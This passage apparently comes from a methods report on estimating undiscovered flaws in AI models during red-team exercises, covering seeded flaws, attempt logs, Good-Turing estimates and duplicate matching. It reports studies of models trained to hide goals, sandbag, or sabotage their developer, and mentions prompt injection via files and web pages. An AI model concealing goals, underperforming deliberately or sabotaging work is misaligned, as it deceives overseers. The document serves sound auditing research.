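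*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, proposes planting errors with the same mix of easy, medium and hard as the natural ones. In its example, a program contains 2,000 errors, including 100 planted ones, and both the planted errors and the total are 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. A tester finds 580 errors, of which 29 are planted, and 580 × 100 / 29 gives the correct total of 2,000, even though the tester finds no hard errors. However, this method requires knowing the natural mix beforehand, and nobody knows it for an AI model.

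Instead of inventing flaws, a developer could restore 20 real ones that it had already repaired. Paina and colleagues did something similar when they had AI agents search old versions of software for bugs that the maintainers later fixed. These flaws are realistic, but someone has already found them, so they are probably easier to find than those nobody has found. The organisers also need to leave out any that a team might know from public reports.

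Whichever kind of planted flaw they use, the organisers should take these flaws off both teams' lists before calculating the overlap. They can also run the random stream's fixed procedure on the cells that contain planted flaws to get a second measurement of its detection rate.

### Putting a flaw into a model or the system around it

The simplest place to plant a flaw is outside the model. The organisers can switch off an output filter for one topic in one language, give a tool a permission it shouldn't have, or add an instruction to the system prompt that makes the model reveal a made-up password under certain conditions. These changes are quick to make and easy to undo. They don't change the model's weights, so most of its natural flaws should stay as they were. The planted flaws should be harmless stand-ins and should exist only in the pinned copy that the developer hosts for the exercise.

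Planting a flaw in the model itself takes further training. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, training each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

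An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of several sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58% of runs overall. For the models trained on documents, the rate was 87% or 83%, depending on how the researchers had trained them not to confess. The average for the models trained on conversations was therefore about 31%, although both groups had the same 14 planted behaviours.

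A difference this large would make the seeding estimate almost meaningless. If organisers planted 20 flaws, red teams would find about 17 at one rate and about 6 at the other. If the teams also found 72 natural flaws, the estimated total of natural flaws would be 85 or 240, depending only on how the organisers planted the 20.

Training may also fail to produce a reliable flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only 7 passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

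If 11 of 20 planted flaws work and the teams find 4, the correct estimate is 72 × 11 / 4 = 198. Organisers who hadn't checked which flaws worked would use 20 instead of 11 and get 360. Before the teams start, organisers should therefore put every planted flaw through the same reproduction test as a reported one. Training can also change the model's other behaviour, so the tested copy may have different natural flaws from the model the developer plans to release.

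### Exercises with planted behaviours

In the best-known exercise of this kind, Marks and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and keep it secret. Four separate teams of researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it, and three succeeded.

Three of the four teams found the planted goal, which shows that independent teams can uncover a behaviour that a model was trained to hide. But because all four were looking for the same goal, we can infer little about how many such behaviours they would miss. Even if we treat them as a random sample of similar teams, three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. To estimate overlap, the organisers need many flaws, so that they can see which ones several teams find and which ones only one team finds.

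People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, but AI agents can start fresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, but when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The chance of finding the flaw therefore depended heavily on how the researchers organised the search, as well as on the flaw itself.

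A second agent, built to search broadly for worrying behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person still had to review the many conversations it flagged. Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not be representative of real ones, so we can't conclude that the agent finds 70% of the flaws in ordinary models.

Some exercises also include models with nothing to find, so organizers can count false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The other three were harmless, but could have odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one of the five correctly. It had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two of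 the five right.

Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models, and only one team, to estimate detection rates. Still, the false accusations are a good reason to plant decoys (odd behaviours that the written policy allows) in a red-team exercise. If the teams report many decoys as flaws, their other findings probably include false ones too, which would inflate the estimated total.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had better results with an easier task in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude to openly sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of its tests, and a human auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

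The agent's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. But its transcripts contained clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged them. If the researchers had kept only the summary reports, they would have concluded that the agent's tests had failed to trigger that sabotage. A red team can also find a planted flaw and leave it out of its report, so the organisers need a record of every attempt to tell whether an unreported flaw was found.

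## Recording effort and logging every attempt

In the invented example, team B missed 32 of team A's 40 flaws. Team B's list of findings can't show whether the team looked for those flaws and failed, or never looked. To find out, the organisers need an *attempt log*, a record of every probe a team made, successful or not.

Suppose the log shows that team B probed the grid cells of 20 of team A's 40 flaws. It found 8, so it missed 12 flaws after trying and never tried to find the other 20. Its detection probability of 0.2 is the product of two numbers:

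P(find) = P(look) × P(find, if it looked) = 0.5 × 0.4

A team needs a broader search if it never probed a cell, and more persistence or a different method if it probed the cell but missed the flaw.

Both problems occur in practice. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models search twelve parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and logged every message and tool call. The models made 110 findings of bugs that still crashed a version of Windows nine months newer. For 77 of these findings, another model had already read the function containing the bug but never reported a bug there. For one of GLM 5.3's findings, all six other models had read the function early in their searches.

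Logs can also explain a misleading estimate. Suppose a test grid contains 200 evenly spread flaws, and two teams each probe half the grid and find 40% of the flaws there, or 40 each. If they chose their halves independently at random, they would be expected to share a quarter of the grid and 8 findings, and the formula would correctly give 40 × 40 / 8 = 200. If they share only a tenth of the grid, the expected overlap falls to 3.2 findings and the estimate rises to 500. Within that tenth, each team finds 8 of the 20 flaws, and the formula correctly gives 8 × 8 / 3.2 = 20. An estimate from so few flaws would be very imprecise, but readers could at least see from the log why 500 is too high.

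Organisers should set a minimum number of attempts, such as 20, before they count a cell as searched, because one probe is not a thorough search. In the Windows study, the number of functions a model read had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found (−0.04), and the number of experiments it ran correlated only weakly with bugs found (0.29).

### What to record

This invented entry contains the fields that the later analyses need.

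| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Team, and person or agent | Team B, tester 3 | Software |
| Time | 12 May, 10:42:07 | Software |
| Model version and settings | Frozen copy 1.2, temperature 1 | Software |
| Place in the conversation | Conversation 418, turn 6 | Software |
| Full input and output | Text, files and tool calls | Software |
| Tokens and money | 2,150 tokens, $0.03 | Software |
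| Working time | 25 minutes, including preparation | Person |
| Grid cell | Medical misinformation, role play, Portuguese, uploaded file | Person |
| Method | Gradual escalation | Person |
| Purpose | Searching, or confirming a known flaw | Person |
| Outcome | Failure, no failure, unclear or service error | Software for service errors, person for the rest |
| Finding it led to | B-17 | Person |

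Existing tools save many of these fields. PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming framework, stores each message with a timestamp, a conversation ID and its position in the conversation, according to the documentation page *pyrit.memory.PromptMemoryEntry*. Users can add free-form labels for details such as the harm category, as *Source code for pyrit.memory.memory_interface* explains, but someone has to choose the right label.

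Labelling conversations instead of single attempts keeps the work manageable. If a team makes 20,000 attempts in 2,000 conversations, and each conversation takes a minute to label, labelling them all takes about 33 hours. An AI model could suggest the labels, and a person could check a sample.

Service errors need their own code in the log because they look like failed attacks. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks by AI models on the same computer system. The paper notes that the researchers' software didn't retry when Claude's servers were overloaded, so Claude's completion rate was lower than the model itself would have achieved.

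The organisers should log every request to the model at a gateway they control, so that teams can't forget to record an attempt or leave one out. Kim and colleagues did something similar, using a program outside the AI agent's reach to log every crash. GPT-6 Sol, the most successful model, caused 431 crashes but submitted only 138 reports. Many of the extra crashes may have been repeats, but a gap like this in a red-team exercise would be a reason to look for unreported flaws.

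The search for unreported flaws has to treat both teams alike. Suppose the organisers search team B's log only for flaws on team A's list, and find 4 that team B triggered without noticing. Team B's total rises to 44 and the overlap to 12, so the estimate falls from 200 to 40 × 44 / 12, or about 147. It falls because every flaw found this way also adds to the overlap. The organisers should either search both logs for every kind of failure or leave unreported flaws out of the estimate.

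### Comparing teams by effort

If teams A and B each found 40 flaws, A in 400 hours and B in 800, then A found one every 10 hours and B one every 20. These rates are most useful when calculated separately for each kind of harm. A team that found two biology flaws in 10 hours barely looked, but if it spent 300 hours, either there were few to find or the team wasn't good at finding them.

Hours are not a useful measure of effort when AI agents do the work. In the 400-attack study, every model took about 30 seconds to reach its first successful exploit, so time hardly differed between them. Wei and colleagues defined their discovery rate as flaws per unit of time, but compared methods at equal numbers of queries. Their automated system found 47 flaws and human experts found 12, so the system found 3.9 times as many. The system could process about 120 queries a minute. If a person needs two minutes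 for each query, the same results would mean that the system found about 940 times as many flaws per hour.

Kim and colleagues measured effort in output tokens, including those the models used for reasoning. Unlike clock time, this measure doesn't depend on how fast a provider's servers are. Each model could use 3 million output tokens on each of the twelve parts of Windows. With that budget, GPT-6 Sol found 116 distinct bugs, Grok 4.7 found 25 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19. But DeepSeek was the cheapest per bug, at $11 compared with $37 for Sol and $165 for Grok. Grok found more bugs per thousand experiments than Sol, about 18 compared with 9.

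The organisers should record hours for people, output tokens for agents, and attempts and money for both, because no single unit of effort works for both kinds of team. They can then compare teams of the same kind directly and report several rates for teams of different kinds.

Organisers can also use effort records to check whether some flaws were easier to find than others, which they can't tell from two teams' counts alone. For each flaw team A found, they count the team's attempts in that flaw's cell before the first success. If all flaws are equally easy to find and the teams work independently, team A should have needed about as many attempts to find the flaws team B also found as to find the rest. If the shared flaws took 5 attempts on average and the others took 60, the shared flaws were probably easier to find, and the estimated total is too low. With only 8 shared flaws, however,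 a small difference could easily be due to chance.

### Plotting new flaws against effort

A *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct flaws found against the effort spent. It usually rises quickly and then flattens. A flat curve does not reliably mean that few flaws remain, and the Windows study shows why. The table gives the number of new bugs that three models found in equal blocks of effort, each a million output tokens per part of Windows.

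| Model | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |

Grok's flat curve showed that Grok was running out of bugs it could find, though many more remained in the code. An estimate from Grok's results alone might put the total at about 25, but Sol found 116 in the same code. Microsoft later fixed 228 vulnerabilities in the version of Windows that the models had searched, and the seven models together had found only 58 of those.

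Sol's results also show the risk of stopping when discoveries slow down. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) describes a rule that ends an automated software test when it reaches new code too slowly. If the organisers had stopped Sol once a block produced fewer than half as many bugs as the first, they would have stopped after the second block and missed 43 bugs.

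The curve should count accepted flaws, not reports. Grok submitted 18, 12 and 12 reports in the three blocks, so a curve of reports would have hidden most of the decline in its accepted flaws.

It is also hard to tell from a short curve whether some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose each team in the invented example works for four weeks. If all 200 flaws are equally likely to be found, a team's expected weekly totals are about 11, 10, 10 and 9. With 40 easy flaws and 160 hard ones, they are about 12, 11, 9 and 8. Each weekly total can easily vary by 3, so the organisers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

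Years of searching may not clearly reduce the number of flaws left to find. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in vulnerability research, cites earlier work that found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature software, but did find a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. A discovery curve is therefore more useful for planning than for estimating the total number of flaws. If a team's curve is rising steadily, the team will probably find more flaws with more hours, while a flat curve is a reason to try another method or team.

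### The Good-Turing estimate

An attempt log also permits an estimate of how likely the next success is to reveal a new flaw. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. An *encounter* here means a successful attempt, one in which the model shows a flaw. If the log contains n encounters, and f₁ flaws appear in only one encounter each, then

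chance that the next encounter shows a new flaw ≈ f₁ / n

In a hypothetical log of 500 successful attempts, 30 flaws appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next successful attempt finds a new flaw is 30 / 500 = 6%. This is also the chance that an attempt picked at random from the 500 found a flaw that doesn't appear in the other 499. If all successful attempts are independent draws from the same source, the next one should have about the same chance of finding a flaw not yet in the log.

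The 6% is the chance that the next success reveals a new flaw. If the teams needed 20,000 attempts to get those 500 successes, the chance that the next attempt reveals one is 30 / 20,000, or about one in 670. Finding the next new flaw would therefore cost roughly 670 times as much as a single attempt. Neither probability can be converted into a count of the flaws that remain.

The margin of error depends on how cautious the organisers want to be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound that holds however common or rare the different flaws are. With 500 encounters and 95% confidence, that bound is 23 percentage points. A standard large-sample approximation gives about 3 points if 12 flaws appeared exactly twice, but without the same guarantee.

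Organisers also make an error if they recalculate the estimate every day and stop at the first low value, because each recalculation is another opportunity for a low value to occur by chance. The method of Li and colleagues allows for repeated checks, but it needs a lot of data. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

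The estimate's meaning depends on who produced the encounters. For software testing, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets it as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources finds a vulnerability that the tester missed. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from ordinary users to estimate the chance that a user meets an unseen defect. This estimate is an upper bound only on average, despite the paper's title. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in 53% of runs.

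The method fails if the teams log each flaw only the first time any of them sees it. The 72 known flaws in the main example would then produce 72 encounters and 72 flaws logged once, and the estimate would be 100% however thoroughly the teams had searched. If each team logs a flaw the first time it sees it, there are 80 encounters and 64 flaws logged once, which gives an equally meaningless 80%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas give the same warning about bug lists with one entry per bug.

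Deliberate repeats cause the opposite error. A tester who finds a new flaw will usually try it again before reporting it. If the testers did this for all 30 flaws seen once, every flaw would have at least two sightings, and the estimate would be zero. The log therefore needs the field that separates searching from confirming, and the organisers should exclude confirmations from the estimate.

The estimate also depends on how finely the judges divide flaws. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that treating paraphrases as different items increases the number of items seen only once, which raises the estimate.

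One attempt can also reveal several new flaws. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give a software example in which a single test reached so much new code that the formula produced a "probability" of about 10. They instead count the tests that contain at least one item seen only once. If the 30 flaws in the invented log appeared in 20 of the 500 successful attempts, this method gives 20 / 500 = 4%.

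### When searchers adapt to what they find

Red-teamers build on prompts that nearly worked and abandon ideas that failed, so their attempts aren't independent draws from a fixed source. Computer scientists have studied the same problem in *fuzzing*, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated each input as an animal and each program behaviour as a species, so that a fuzzer's log could yield a Good-Turing estimate. The experiments used AFL, a fuzzer that adapts by keeping inputs that reach new code and varying them. Over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing six programs, the estimates had fairly little bias, and the bias shrank as the number of inputs grew.

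However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk when the fuzzer adapts. A tester who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety they indicated. This happens because an adaptive search becomes more likely to find a particular error as it goes on, so estimates based on its past results are too low.

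The attack template from the example about leaks would have the same effect. Before a team invents the template, the 20 flaws it can exploit almost never appear in the log. They therefore add almost nothing to the number of flaws seen once, even though the team may have found all 20 a week later.

Estimators built for adaptive fuzzing haven't solved the problem. Lee and Böhme tested three of them on eight programs. One gave estimates at least 100 times too low on every program. Another typically gave estimates about 70 times too high, and Lee and Böhme's improved version of it typically gave estimates about 33 times too high.

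People can also bias the estimate upwards. If testers avoid a flaw after finding it, few flaws appear twice, and the share seen only once is too large. Organisers therefore can't assume that a Good-Turing estimate from red-team logs errs on the safe side.

The organisers can, however, test the estimate on their own data. Suppose that after three weeks they estimate an 8% chance that an encounter will show a new flaw, and the fourth week produces 125 encounters. About 10 of those should show new flaws, or slightly fewer because the chance falls as the teams find more. If 25 do, the estimate was too low, and the organisers shouldn't trust the one they calculate at the end.

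Li and colleagues offer a more rigorous method for automated teams, which lets a tester choose tasks in light of earlier results as long as the log records the probability of choosing each one. If the tester drew a task five times as often as it occurs in real use, a new failure on that task counts as a fifth of a failure. An AI agent that picks grid cells with a random number generator can record these probabilities, but a person can't say how likely they were to have a particular idea.

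### Difficulties in keeping the log

A log of attempts records little of a tester's thinking. A tester may spend an afternoon planning an attack that works on the first try, and the log will show only one attempt and a few hundred tokens. It also won't show which cells the tester considered but decided weren't worth probing. A short note every half-day on time spent and ideas rejected captures some of this. Agents' records have gaps too. In the Windows study, 12 of the 84 searches had incomplete records of which functions the model had read, so a rehearsal should check the log as well as the target.

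The log will also contain hazardous text, possibly including real people's data or working instructions for a weapon. The organisers should encrypt the inputs and outputs and store them separately from the other fields. Judges need the text to match and rerun findings, but only for the cases assigned to them, and analysts who count attempts, tokens and cells don't need it at all. If an AI judge reads the log, it should have no access to tools or the internet, because an attack written to hijack the target might also hijack the judge. Before collecting any text, the organisers should set a date for deleting it.

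Testers may search differently when they know someone will read every attempt. They may avoid crude, embarrassing or speculative prompts, and if every team avoids the same ones, the estimate will miss the flaws those prompts would have revealed. If the organisers use the log to check hours, some testers may send pointless prompts to look busy. Organisers can help by telling testers in advance who will read the log, replacing their names with codes, and comparing teams without ranking individuals.

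## Agreeing in advance when two findings count as the same flaw

Even with a complete attempt log, someone has to decide whether findings from two teams are the same flaw. The organisers therefore need a *matching rule*, a written test for making that decision.

The table shows how a few wrong decisions change the result of Chapman's formula in the invented example.

| Judges' mistake (invented example) | Overlap | Known flaws | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
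|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 72 | 186 | 114 |
| They miss 2 true matches | 6 | 74 | 239 | 165 |
| They make 4 false matches | 12 | 68 | 128 | 60 |
| They overlook that team A reported 10 unshared flaws twice | 8 | 82 | 231 | 149 |

False matches are easy to make because there are so many pairs to compare. Two lists of 40 findings give 1,600 pairs, and 1,592 of them are different flaws. A judge who wrongly matches only one in 400 of those produces the 4 false matches in the table. Biologists who identify animals from DNA in hair or droppings have the same problem. If they check too few genetic markers, two animals look like one and the population seems smaller than it is.

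### What "the same flaw" could mean

The next table lists six invented findings, three from each team. The last column gives the cause, which the developer worked out afterwards.

| Finding | Technique | Harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Role play | Unsafe drug dose | Weak filter setting |
| A2 | Role play | Phishing email | Weak filter setting |
| A3 | Hidden instructions, in a file | Leaked contact list | File reader |
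| B1 | Role play | Unsafe drug dose | Weak filter setting |
| B2 | Request in Portuguese | Phishing email | Weak filter setting |
| B3 | Hidden instructions, on a web page | Leaked contact list | Web browser tool |

All six prompts have different wording. The counts depend on which rule the judges use:

| Two findings match if they share | Team A's flaws | Team B's flaws | Overlap | Distinct flaws | Chapman's estimate |
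|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| The technique and the harm | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.3 |
| The technique | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The harm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The cause | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |

Six findings are far too few for a real estimate, but the range from 3 to 15 comes from the matching rule alone.

Counting two findings as the same flaw only when their prompts match is too narrow. Two teams will hardly ever write the same prompt unless they copy it from the same public collection, so the overlap would be close to zero however thoroughly they searched. An attacker can also reword a prompt in seconds.

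Matching by harm is too broad. The test grid in the invented example has 20 harms, so the count could never exceed 20. If each harm had 10 of the 200 flaws, each team's 40 findings would cover about 18 harms, the teams would share about 16, and the two-sample formula would give 20. That is the correct number of harms the model can be made to cause, but the developer still wouldn't know how many ways of causing them remain.

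Matching by cause is closest to what a developer wants to know, because one repair removes one cause. It also groups findings differently from the other rules. In the table, it counts a role-play attack and a request in Portuguese as the same flaw, and two hidden-instruction attacks that look almost identical as different flaws.

Many of the 200 flaw reports that McGregor and colleagues received in the DEF CON exercise had a shared cause of this kind. They directly or indirectly reflected one design choice, the way the filter sent flagged prompts back to the model. Those reports would count as many flaws if matched by technique but as one if matched by cause.

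A cause that large also biases the estimate. Suppose 50 of the 200 flaws in the invented example come from one filter setting, and each team finds 10 of those 50, with 2 in common. If flaws are matched by cause, those 50 count as one, so the model has 151 flaws, each team has found 31, and the overlap is 7. The two-sample formula gives 31 × 31 / 7 = 137, which is too low because both teams found the filter setting but each found only a fifth of the other flaws.

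For most exercises, the best main rule is probably that two findings count as the same flaw if they share both the technique and the harm. Judges can apply this rule using only the reports and the log. The results depend on how finely the organisers divide techniques, since "role play" could be one technique or a separate one for every character the model plays. The organisers can settle this before any findings come in by using the list of techniques in the test grid.

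The rule also has to apply within each team's list. At DEF CON, the most common reason judges rejected a report was that it gave another example of a known kind of failure instead of showing a systematic flaw. Participants could also mass-produce jailbreaks to collect the $50 payments for single prompts. A team paid per finding has the same reason to report one flaw as several.

### How PROBE matches software bugs

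Software engineers can judge whether two bugs are the same by asking whether fixing one would also fix the other. Because a bug has a location in the code, a programmer can test this by changing those lines and running the program again to see what still fails. For PROBE, their study of AI agents that search for bugs, Paina and colleagues built a mostly automatic two-step matcher based on this question.

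The first step is a filter that computes six measures of similarity for each pair and keeps the pair if any one of them reaches its threshold. One measures how far the line numbers overlap. Two compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The other three count shared words, variable names and function calls, giving rare ones more weight. Paina and colleagues set the thresholds to keep all 217 known duplicates in a set of 3,770 pairs, and on new data the filter kept 472 of 474 duplicates.

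In the second step, an AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reads the two reports without the similarity scores. It decides whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other.

The researchers tested the matcher on 307 findings from three projects, which formed 17,177 pairs. Experts had confirmed 67 of these pairs as matches. The filter kept 2.7% of the pairs, including all 67 matches. In each of five runs, the judge model found 65 or 66 of the 67 and added at most one false match. On average, 98.8% of the matches it reported were correct (precision), and it found 97.6% of the true matches (recall).

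All of its errors were on three pairs where it was debatable whether one fix would resolve both bugs. At these error rates, the judges in the invented example would miss about 0.2 of the 8 true matches and add about 0.1 false ones, so the estimate would hardly change.

*Shared cause* turned out not to be transitive, so bug 1 can match bug 2 and bug 2 can match bug 3 even if bug 1 doesn't match bug 3. When Paina and colleagues merged duplicates in their reference list, they combined all the bugs in such a chain into one. To keep chains from growing too easily, they used a stricter prompt for this step, which required the bugs to have the same root cause. The merging removed 44 of 2,501 bugs.

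*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes a similar check on a judge model. Two doctoral students in security decided whether each of 50 findings matched a known vulnerability, without seeing the model's decisions. They agreed with each other every time, and the model agreed with them on 48 findings and missed a match on the other two. The researchers then checked every match the model had accepted in the whole study and found that one was false. In an overlap exercise, a judge model that misses matches more often than it accepts false ones would make the estimated total number of flaws too high.

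Organisers of a red-team exercise can copy the second step more easily than the first, because most of the filter's measures rely on code. They may not need a filter. The 80 findings in the invented example form 3,160 pairs, including pairs from the same team. Paina and colleagues paid $1,007 to judge 180,287 pairs when they merged ten runs of one agent, or about 0.56 cents per pair. At that price, judging all 3,160 pairs would cost about $18.

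### Why the question is harder for a language model

PROBE's accuracy figures apply to bugs in code. For a language model, it is often unclear whether two findings share a cause, because the cause of a harmful answer usually lies somewhere in billions of numerical weights, and no one can identify the faulty ones the way a programmer can identify a faulty line.

The answer also depends on which repair the developer chooses. Retraining the model to refuse more often changes many behaviours at once and could stop most of the 72 known flaws, so those would count as one flaw under this test. If the developer instead adds a filter that blocks one exact phrase, it stops a single prompt, so every wording would count as a separate flaw.

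The test still works for parts of the system outside the model. At DEF CON, the organisers could have replaced the second request to the model with a fixed refusal, then rerun all the successful prompts. The prompts that stopped working would have shared the second request as a cause.

For the model itself, organisers can use a narrow mitigation as a substitute. Suppose the judges can't agree whether A1 and B1 are the same flaw. Someone who has seen only A1 writes a short system-prompt instruction that stops it. The organisers add the instruction to a spare copy of the target and rerun both findings ten times. They then repeat the test with an instruction written from B1 alone. If each instruction stops both findings, the two count as one flaw.

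This test needs controls, because an instruction to refuse all medical questions would stop both A1 and B1 even if they were different flaws. The organisers should also rerun about five unrelated findings and some harmless questions on the same subject. If the unrelated findings stop reproducing or the model refuses the harmless questions, the mitigation was too broad to show whether A1 and B1 share a flaw. A failure can also disappear by chance. One that occurs on 30% of tries will be absent from all ten reruns about 3% of the time, even without a mitigation.

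With two mitigations, two disputed findings and five controls, each disputed pair takes 140 reruns, plus the harmless questions. That is practical for a dozen pairs but not for 3,160. The test also measures whether two findings respond to the same repair, which is only indirect evidence that they share a cause inside the model.

### What usability researchers found

Usability researchers have compared the findings of independent testers for decades. The testers look for features of a website or program that confuse users. These problems, like flaws in a language model, have no agreed boundaries.

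Rolf Molich, a Danish usability consultant, has led a series of Comparative Usability Evaluation studies in which professionals separately evaluate the same product. In one, 17 teams evaluated a New York hotel's website and reported 340 different issues. Only nine of these were reported by more than half of the teams, and 205 were each reported by only one team.

The estimated total number of issues depends heavily on how findings are matched. With 17 teams and 340 distinct issues, 205 of them reported by only one team, the simple jackknife formula gives 340 + (16/17) × 205, or about 533. If 40 of those 205 were restatements of issues that several other teams had reported, the formula would give 300 + (16/17) × 165, or about 455.

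People list different problems even when they review the same evidence. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) had nine experienced professionals analyse the same recorded test sessions. On average, each reported 33% of the group's combined list of problems. Vague writing makes such lists harder to compare. When Molich ran the exercise with 35 professionals in the United States and Germany, 55 of their 1,333 comments were too unclear to assign to any problem.

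In a study by Hornbæk and Frøkjær, fifty novice evaluators ran usability tests and then matched the resulting problems, first alone and then in teams. Ten experts independently matched the same problems. Individuals, teams and experts all found overlaps of similar size, but they fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. If two judges each report an overlap of 8, they could have matched different pairs, so the equal counts are weak evidence that they made the same decisions.

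The matches also depend on the matching technique. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 52 novices match the same problem descriptions, each using one of four techniques. One technique was to ask whether the problems had similar solutions, which resembles the software engineers' test. The four techniques produced different numbers of matches and matched different problems.

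In a red-team exercise, some pairs of findings are plainly the same flaw, most are plainly different, and a written rule can settle many of the rest by convention. Hornbæk and Frøkjær's conclusion from the earlier study, that researchers shouldn't assume a correct matching exists, therefore goes a little too far for this setting. But an estimate that uses such a rule counts flaws as the rule defines them, so the rule has to appear beside the number.

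People agree more easily about broad categories than fine ones. MeasuringU's *Frameworks for classifying UI problems* reviews studies that measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In one study, ten experts classified 15 problems using a decision tree with up to six levels. Kappa was 0.98 at the top level and 0.30 at the sixth. In another study, two evaluators classified 39 problems by cause, with a kappa of 0.04. Such low agreement is another reason not to ask judges to guess the causes of a language model's failures.

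### Writing and testing the rule

For the invented example, the rule could read:

> Two findings count as the same flaw if they use the same technique to cause the same harm, as defined in the attached lists. A difference in wording, language or setting makes a new flaw only if the failure disappears without it. If one conversation causes two harms, it counts as two findings. If the judges still disagree after discussion, they use the mitigation test to decide.

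The organisers should include a dozen worked examples, mostly borderline ones. A pair of findings in which one team had the model play a pharmacist and the other had it play a nurse is more useful than a pair anyone would match.

They also need a report form that gives the judges enough detail to compare findings. Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson found in *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports* that existing matching methods lacked rigour or generality, and proposed a structured report as part of the solution. But Capra warned, in a dissertation on how usability professionals describe problems, that a structured form can change which problems people notice as well as how they describe them. Capra let evaluators write freely and had three judges match the reports separately, accepting whatever at least two agreed on.

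Organizers can avoid most of this problem by using a red-team form that collects only the steps, the model's output and the policy clause it broke. The judges can assign the technique afterwards. They should also read the logged conversation, because spot checks at DEF CON found several reports whose arguments didn't fit their data.

Before the exercise, two judges should try the rule on old findings, such as reports about an earlier version of the model. Fifty findings form 1,225 pairs, and the organisers should choose them so that at least 20 or 30 pairs are likely matches. Even if a judge makes no false match in about 1,200 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as one in 400, at 95% confidence, which is enough to produce the 4 false matches that lower the estimate to 128. The pilot is therefore more useful for finding where the rule is ambiguous than for measuring the rate of false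 matches.

### Judging without knowing the teams

The judges shouldn't know which team reported which finding. A judge who works for the developer may prefer a low estimate of the total number of flaws, and every match between the teams lowers it. Even a neutral judge might merge two findings too readily if they know that the same team reported both.

The organisers can put all 80 findings in one shuffled list, replace the names with codes and convert the reports to a common format. The judges may still recognise an automated team's prompts from their style. They also shouldn't see the running total of matches.

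Two judges should work through the list separately before discussing it, although the evidence that discussion distorts matching is mixed. *Problems of consolidating usability problems* (2008) had ten novices work alone and then together to merge usability problems, and found that they merged too leniently when together because they were open to persuasion.

*Novice Evaluators' Behavior when Consolidating Usability Problems Individually or Collaboratively* (Hvannberg and Law, 2017) found that eight students also merged more problems when they worked in pairs. Their confidence rose for 56% of the merged problems and fell for 2%. But the students had already removed duplicates from their own lists when they worked alone, and adding a partner's list would naturally introduce more.

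A larger study, *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators* (2020), gave 45 novices the same job of combining four lists, either alone or with a partner, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Working separately first is still worthwhile because it takes little extra effort and the organisers can't measure agreement between judges who decided everything together.

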